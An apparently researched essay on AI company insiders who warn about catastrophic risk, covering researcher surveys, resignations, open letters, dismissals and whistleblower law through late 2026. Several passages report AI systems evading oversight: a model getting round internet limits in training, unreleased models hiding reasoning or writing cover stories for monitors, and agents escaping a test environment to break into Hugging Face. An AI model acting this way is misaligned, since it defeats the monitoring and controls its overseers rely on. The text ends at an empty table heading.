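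Hinton already expected people to misuse AI research in 2015, when Bostrom asked him why he continued it. He answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. In 2023 he came to think the danger would arrive sooner, and he was perhaps freer to discuss it. He was famous and past the usual retirement age, so he had little to lose. But the timing of his warning doesn't show that Google had been keeping him quiet, since he said his opinion had changed only recently.

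Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. He has written that he had known the arguments for years, partly from Russell's work, but had not taken them seriously because human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made him reconsider. He also wrote that he had been reluctant because researchers want to feel good about their work, and it is painful to conclude that one's life's work might do great harm. Worry about his children and grandson overcame this reluctance.

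This fits surveys of toxicologists, which suggested that people tend to doubt bad news about their own products, except that Bengio worked at a university and his stake in the subject was intellectual. Both men described their change of mind after it happened, so their accounts may be neater than the events were. Neither claimed to have learned a secret. Anyone could use ChatGPT, and the argument had been in print for decades.

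In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the same sentence.

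| Who, and when | Audience | Expert in computing or AI? | Worked for a developer? | Unpublished knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Newspaper readers | No | No | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Radio listeners | Yes | Yes | Yes, of wartime machines |
| Good, 1959 | IBM researchers | Yes | No? | Yes, of wartime machines |
| Wiener, 1960 | Scientists | Yes | No | Little |
| Yudkowsky, 2000s | Mostly online readers | Disputed | No | No |
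| Bostrom, 2014 | Book readers | No | No | No |
| Russell, 2014 | General readers | Yes | No | Little |
| Hinton, 2023 | The world's press | Yes | Until that month | Probably |
| Bengio, 2023 | Researchers and governments | Yes | No | Little |

Insiders warned first about AI if the history starts in 1951, but outsiders did, by more than a decade, if it starts in 2000, when the modern campaign began. On the later timeline, the most eminent insiders joined the outsiders when the danger began to look close. The argument was old by 2023, but the insiders who warned that year added their reputations and their estimate of how fast the systems were improving, which outsiders could not easily judge.

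### What AI researchers say when asked

The views of famous signatories show little about what the rest of the field thinks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies (10%). Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He found most of his safety researchers, who study how to prevent harm from AI, through a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and six of the statements bear most directly on how worried people are. Field defined "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science and technology.

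| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
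| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

The groups are smaller than the total suggests. Every average for safety researchers is a whole number divided by seven, and every industry average a whole number divided by fourteen, so the comparison appears to rest on seven safety researchers, fourteen people in industry and about 55 academics. The standard deviation of answers to the first statement, which measures how widely they varied, was 1.19. The standard error of the gap between industry and academics, roughly how far chance alone would typically move it, is therefore:

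1.19 × √(1/55 + 1/14) ≈ 0.36

The gap was 0.30, so it could easily be chance. People in industry were less worried than academics on the first three of the six statements and more worried on the last three. Unlike the toxicologists, AI researchers in this sample did not divide clearly by employer.

The gap between safety researchers and academics on the first statement was 1.70, more than three times its standard error. This may show only that people who worry about catastrophe choose to work on preventing it, especially since so many came from one fellowship. Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. He infers that explaining these ideas might narrow the disagreement, though people who are already worried may read more about the subject. Either way,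 people could have expertise in building AI without having met the argument for its danger. About 35% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, the remedy that Turing had mentioned in 1951 and Wiener had questioned in 1960.

AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. According to Kestin and Soares, one question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The results combine university and company researchers, so they can't be used to tell whether answers differed by employer.

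Kestin and Soares asked almost the same question at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026, but told respondents to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Soares gave the lecture, which was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before it began, the median answer among 89 attendees was between 40% and 60%. The answers of the 25 who studied or worked at a university did not differ significantly from those of the other 64. However, most of the audience were not AI researchers, and people who attend a lecture about that book are not typical of any profession.

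### The people the surveys miss

The staff of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, matter most for a study of insiders because they see a model's behaviour months before the public does. A researcher in "industry" may work at such a company or may build fraud detectors for a bank, and Field had only fourteen people in that category, too few to separate the two groups. Samples of conference authors also favour people whose employers let them publish, and companies may not publish the work most relevant to loss of control.

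These surveys, like those of toxicologists, measure only judgement. An employee who puts the risk at 20% because of a published essay would give the same answer as one who does so because of an unreleased test. A more useful survey would sample staff by company, guarantee anonymity, and include separate questions on whether they had seen worrying evidence that the public had not, whom they had told, and what they expected to happen if they told anyone else. It would also need to include people who had resigned. Without such a survey, the public hears mainly from the few employees who have spoken out since 2024.

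## Which AI company employees have warned since 2024, and at what cost?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts him among eight people known for their safety concerns who left between February and May that year. OpenAI had fired two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

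Jan Leike made the most specific complaint. He had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

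### Signing away the right to criticise

Companies use two kinds of agreement to limit what former staff can say. A confidentiality agreement protects information, so someone who signs one may call the company reckless but may not publish its test results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it relies only on newspaper reports.

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep its existence secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk a stake he valued at about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI released former staff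 from the agreement.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", in a passage that NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes, and they asked companies for four things:

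- to stop forbidding criticism about risks, and stop punishing it by taking away equity;
- to set up an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

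OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial.

*The Open Letter*, a comment from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, called the letter disappointing because it dealt with contracts instead of bias, misinformation or loss of control. The letter named those dangers in only one sentence and gave no evidence that a particular model was unsafe. But the signatories were asking for permission to warn, so it would have been odd for them to publish confidential details first.

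In July 2024, OpenAI employees sent a letter of complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators and made them give up their federal right to whistleblower rewards, according to *Varsku fra AI-ansatte* (2024), an account of a Reuters report in the Norwegian newspaper Finansavisen. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave Reuters the letter, said the agreements seemed to discourage people from speaking up.

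In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI staff, Nobel laureates and law professors asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Nisan Stiennon, who had left OpenAI five years earlier, said the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. OpenAI answered that the restructuring would strengthen its nonprofit parent. By June 2025, Axios had counted at least ten people who had left leading AI companies over serious concerns about the technology, according to Holod's *СМИ* (2025).

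### Anthropic's staff and "Pacing the Frontier"

Until 2026 most of the public criticism by insiders concerned OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly. On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published his resignation letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a set of connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no model, incident or decision, so the letter gave readers nothing specific to act on.

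On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of 1,134 employees at AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324.

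The signatories included some of the industry's most senior people, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, its co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Junior researchers who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses, at little risk to their careers.

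The request was also mild. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes the statement that society "may need the option to buy time". Signers did not have to claim that their employer was doing anything wrong or that development should slow down now.

The number of signatories does not show how common the concern was. Anthropic told investors that it had about 5,300 employees, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. The 1,324 signatories, who came from several companies, equal only a quarter of that number. But many employees do no research, and some may have agreed without signing.

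### Coxon and the colleagues who backed him

Jacob Coxon went much further when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge quantity of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose words that sound sensible when they talk to the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic understood them but was racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

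Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, and that he was optimistic about companies coordinating. He also urged researchers at AI laboratories to call for different conditions.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon the same day. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research (getting AI systems to want what people want), wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also said the risk from present models is low, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

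Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down". If he is right about seniority, AI companies do not fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which managers committed to a technology are surer of it than the people who test it. But he gave no figures, and he may know the senior staff who work on safety better than those who sell products.

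In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) treated the episode as unusual because earlier resignations had rarely drawn support from current employees. Speaking under one's own name while still employed is riskier than writing a resignation letter, although Hubinger softened his criticism by adding that Anthropic was trying its best.

Marks insisted on speaking in a personal capacity, but the distinction between employees' views and their company's was easily lost. The Hungarian news site 444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026) attributed the figure of more than 10% to Anthropic, when it was Hubinger's own estimate.

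Within days Joe Benton, who had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, called for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, 2026). On 3 October Geoffrey Irving wrote in Time that developing AI more intelligent than people had about a 50% chance of destroying humanity. He had already left OpenAI and DeepMind for a research organisation called Resolution, and no longer worked for a company that trained such systems.

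### Robinson, the unreleased models and Zarkesh

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI also became public on 3 October, with an essay in *The Atlantic*. He complained about how the company worked, which he was well placed to judge. He had spent three and a half years there, led the writing of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities), and overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

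Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that OpenAI finds problems by releasing products and then fixing them, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. His example was a model that got round limits on its internet access during training. The monitoring system should have stopped the model automatically but only alerted staff. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

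The warnings that revealed most about the technology came from anonymous sources. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November 2026, describes internal debates at the two companies. Its more than two dozen sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

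Researchers had relied on models writing out their reasoning, so that monitors could spot plans to break the rules. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Some of the sources may not have been employees. Mills describes them as familiar with the debates, and some of those she quotes on whether to keep training were outside the two companies. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from these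 employees.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he no longer felt confident the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He published the letter under his own name on 26 November, about three months after resigning, and updated it on 1 December.

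Zarkesh argued that Anthropic's reason for existing, that careful people should lead the race, makes it easy to excuse compromises that keep the company ahead. He said it also gives staff a reason to think badly of rivals, because the more trustworthy OpenAI looks, the harder it is to justify racing it. He had not seen the extent of his own motivated reasoning, he said, until he left. He cited Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and said the company's hostility towards OpenAI and China hampered cooperation.

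He also credited Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work. *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, an article on the Chinese news site ITHome, says that Amodei announced several measures to slow the development of the next model at about the time the letter drew attention. The letter already mentions the delay, so it can't have caused the delay.

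### Three dismissals and two explanations

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job and that nobody would tell him what he had said wrong or when. He believed OpenAI really dismissed him because he had been warning colleagues for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post.

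Balesni said that OpenAI made the same complaint on his exit call, that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied it, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter on 8 October, the three said that they had coordinated their conversations with outsiders with board members and senior executives, and that they were not the source of a news site's story about new, less monitorable designs. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers.

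OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it agreed with the letter on monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI did not specify the breach in its note, which Financial Express published in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

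Outsiders cannot tell whether the three dismissals were justified without seeing the evidence, and OpenAI says it keeps such matters private. The company may have found something serious that it cannot describe without revealing the secret, or it may have enforced a vague rule against people who had become inconvenient. The remaining staff have no better way to tell, so the dismissals may discourage them from talking to outside safety groups in either case.

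Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 led to a similar dispute. In an interview that June, he said OpenAI had cited as a reason for firing him a safety document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He thought a memo he had sent to the board criticising the company's security had also counted against him. When Silicon published *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* shortly after the firing, it was still unclear what he was supposed to have leaked.

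### Shares before and after a stock market listing

AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, which usually vest over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares, even if the company doesn't want to punish them. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left before his equity vested. His former employer was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion within weeks.

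Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq exchange that autumn, which probably changed what its employees risk by speaking out. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company allows it, so a critic may be left with shares they can't sell. Once a company is listed, staff can sell on the open market, normally after a lock-up period of up to six months. An employee who has sold their vested shares has much less that the company can threaten to take away, and a critic with millions can afford a lawyer.

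On the other hand, a listed company's share price can fall the day a warning is published. Every colleague who still holds shares then loses money, which may make them less forgiving. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time on 24 November, the day Axios published its report, according to IBTimes UK. There is no way to know whether the report caused the fall, but colleagues may suspect that it did.

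Listed companies also have to disclose their risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. The company would therefore find it awkward to punish an employee for saying that AI might end humanity. But employees who reveal unreleased test results may now be disclosing information that could move the share price.

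### Why ordinary whistleblower law often does not apply

Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. In California, where most frontier AI companies are based, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. No law prohibits training a model that might escape human control, and the Right to Warn signatories cited this gap in protection as their reason for asking companies to make promises of their own.

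Employees can get round the gap by reporting that the company has broken some other law. The 2024 complaint to the SEC did this, relying on federal rules that forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations. Anthropic's listing makes another route easier, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An employee who knew that the company had lied to investors about a safeguard could report the lie. But the Act covers reports to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor, and would not protect an employee who posted the same facts on social media.

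California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers who report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects people who report violations of the act, and forbids contracts that prevent either kind of report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

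However, SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out:

- most engineers and researchers, including many who train the models;
- contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers;
- anyone who goes to a journalist, an outside safety group or the public, since it protects only reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the authority to act.

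Coxon worked on pretraining and Zarkesh on infrastructure, so SB 53 would probably not have covered either even if they had reported internally. Hubinger, Marks and Robinson probably had jobs the law covers, but they spoke to the public. The law might protect the concerns Korbak raised with managers at OpenAI if they met its standard of danger. It would not protect what he told METR, which is neither a government body nor part of the company. OpenAI says it dismissed him for mishandling information.

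The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, where they could win reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not make staff sign away these rights. The bill has not become law, and its "substantial and specific" test would be hard for someone like Hubinger to meet, since he fears a system that does not exist yet.

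European Union law also ties protection to a breach of law, but the EU has more AI rules that a company can break. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in many areas, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Ignoring such a risk could therefore be a breach in the EU, whereas in the United States it might be legal. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious.

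This helps an employee in Paris or Dublin more than one in San Francisco. An American could report to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, but a European court could do little if the employee were fired under a Californian contract.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has had a broader rule since 1998. The Public Interest Disclosure Act protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is being, or is likely to be, endangered, even if no offence is involved. But British tribunals have taken "likely" to mean probable, so an employee who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might not be protected.

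### What the warnings revealed

Some of these warnings contained facts that the public could not have learned otherwise, while others argued from what anyone could read.

| Warning | Still employed? | What the speaker stood to lose | Non-public knowledge in the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, governance researcher, April 2024 | No | About $1.7 million in shares | His loss of confidence in the company's leaders |
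| Leike, team leader, May 2024 | No | Possibly shares | His team's shortage of computing power |
| Right to Warn, 13 signatories, June 2024 | Five were | Jobs and shares | No technical facts |
| Sharma, team leader, February 2026 | No | Unknown | Nothing specific |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, over 1,300 signatories, July 2026 | Yes | Little | None |
| Coxon, researcher, September 2026 | No | Unvested shares | What executives say in private |
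| Hubinger and Marks, team leaders, September 2026 | Yes | Jobs and shares | How worried their colleagues are |
| Robinson, head of safety reports, October 2026 | No | Unknown | How OpenAI rushes from launch to launch |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, safety researchers, October 2026 | No, dismissed | Future jobs | What OpenAI told them when it dismissed them |
| Sources for Axios, November 2026 | Many apparently were | Jobs, shares and lawsuits | How unreleased models behave |
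| Zarkesh, team leader, November 2026 | No | Unknown | Attitudes inside Anthropic |

Most of the people who gave their names revealed what insiders think or how a company works. This is useful because outsiders can't tell from a cautious press release whether the executives behind it are frightened. Coxon's claim about private fears can also be partly checked, since Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names.

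Robinson described one model that got round its internet limits during training, but the anonymous sources made much broader claims. These would matter most if true, but they are the hardest to check because outsiders cannot question the sources or test the models they described. Mills reported the claims without publishing test results, and the companies' replies neither confirmed nor denied the details.

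Outside investigators can sometimes get such evidence without a whistleblower. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records after the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ, and METR published a detailed report. Employees such as Korbak still had to help the investigators, which is one reason his dismissal worried people outside the company.

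## Do the four conditions predict when AI insiders warn?

The four conditions came from cases in biology, weapons and industry. Warnings from AI companies played no part in choosing them, so they can be used to test the conditions. Someone who had applied the conditions to AI at the end of 2023 would have made roughly the forecasts below. To limit hindsight, each forecast repeats only what its condition implied for the historical cases.

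| Condition | Forecast for AI from 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Insiders warn first while few outsiders understand the technology | Right about particular new models, wrong about the general danger |
| Secrecy | Warnings come from people who have seen models that the public hasn't | Right for anonymous sources, wrong for most named ones |
| University employment | Professors speak and company staff stay quiet | Wrong |
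| Career security | Senior, wealthy and departing people speak | Right about the departing, doubtful about the rest |

The novelty condition doesn't hold for loss of control in general, because outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had warned of it for years. Insiders did warn first about what particular models can do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Outsiders could not have warned about Mythos, mainly because Anthropic had not released it, so the example supports the secrecy condition at least as much as novelty.

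According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the big AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. The anonymous sources Mills quoted in November 2026 described a danger in unreleased models that only insiders could see, as we would expect when companies keep their models secret.

Most named critics revealed no technical secret, though, and some of their reasons, such as distrust of their managers, did not depend on one. The companies also disclosed more than one would expect of organisations with a dangerous secret. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, whereas the Manhattan Project published nothing comparable during the war.

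Of the four conditions, university employment predicts warnings least well. More than 1,300 company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and several others criticised their own employers by name. Professors may still warn at a higher rate, but nobody has counted. Recruitment could explain this failure. Chemical companies seem to attract toxicologists who tolerate more risk, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and presumably hired people who shared their worry. Nvidia, a chip maker with a different history, fits the condition better. Jensen Huang, who runs it, called the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware, although he also said that the laboratories would have to shut if their models proved unsafe.

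Career security clearly fits part of the evidence, since nine of the eleven people named in the table of employee warnings had resigned or lost their jobs when they went public. But some resigned because they were already alarmed, so leaving may have been a result of their worry rather than what freed them to voice it. Kokotajlo's case goes against the wealth prediction, since he put most of his family's money at risk.

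Rank is also a doubtful predictor. At least half of the eleven had led teams, but Coxon drew by far the most attention, and he was a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. *Behind the Curtain* put his posts at 142 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Leike's resignation post and about one million for Sharma's. The cost model assumed that senior people are more likely to be heard, which was not true here, unless Hubinger's support the same day gave Coxon some authority.

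### Is the alarm good for business?

All four conditions assume that people who warn of a danger believe in it and want somebody to prevent it. Many critics of the AI industry doubt that this is true, at least of its executives.

Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with tobacco companies in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. In December 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that the harms their products already cause look small. They can then present themselves as the only people able to control what they have built.

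His evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed the open letter asking for a pause, but none of them paused. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

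The Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI, made a similar case when the extinction statement came out in May 2023. Dylan Baker, an engineer there, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker said it distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data, biased algorithms and the industry's effect on the climate. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight, though he told the magazine that most of them meant well. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, replied that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them.

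The three claims in these arguments are that alarm advertises the product, wins rules the companies like, and distracts from present harm. The third is the hardest to test, because nobody knows what politicians would have done in 2023 without the warnings. The sequence of events Kayser-Bril describes fits it, but the Commission could have weakened the act for other reasons. He also notes that the nuclear industry always played down its catastrophic risks. He takes this to show how unusual the AI strategy is, but it could equally mean that frightening people is a poor way to sell things.

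Share prices give a rough test of the advertising claim. AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September 2026 after Amodei, Altman and others called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But investors may have disliked the prospect of a slowdown and still taken the talk of danger as proof of AI's power. Two months later, Anthropic listed extinction-level dangers in its prospectus, and investors still wanted several times as many shares as it was selling, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported. The warnings evidently did not put buyers off, but the demand doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

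The sceptics have better evidence on rules, and some of it comes from Wiblin, a podcast host who takes the danger of extinction seriously. His *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. The government could halt the training of a model only by proving an imminent risk of catastrophe to a single court in Washington, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. A company that wanted alarm without strict rules might write such a bill, but so might a company that feared both catastrophe and clumsy regulators.

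The claim that the rules favour large companies is weaker. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would put the heaviest duties on companies that train the most capable models and the lightest on those that only use other companies' tools. Large companies can afford compliance more easily, but a small company would have few duties unless it trained such a model. President Trump found the calls for regulation suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

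The commercial explanation works less well for employees. Coxon in effect denied it when he wrote that executives were more frightened in private than in public, since an advertiser would sound more frightened in public. He also had nothing to gain from a higher share price, because he left before his equity vested. Robinson's essay, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), says that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and attacks that method, so it is unlikely to have been meant as promotion.

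Executives have more to gain, but their statements don't consistently match their interests either. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when he had a product to sell, he said he did not think people would go extinct. In interviews between 2016 and 2023, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all played down the danger, although they were selling AI too.

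A more plausible version is that the fear is sincere and companies tolerate it when it suits them. If so, we would expect companies to welcome general alarm and punish specific disclosures. OpenAI's conduct fits this so far. Altman said the company had helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, which accused no company of anything. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers whose work involved talking to outsiders about its models. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave other reasons both times (in the executive's case, sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies), so the pattern may be a coincidence.

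### Incidents and the example of colleagues

People may also warn because something has just gone wrong, or because a colleague has just spoken out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and the table counts days from that date.

| Date | Statement | Days from the disclosure |
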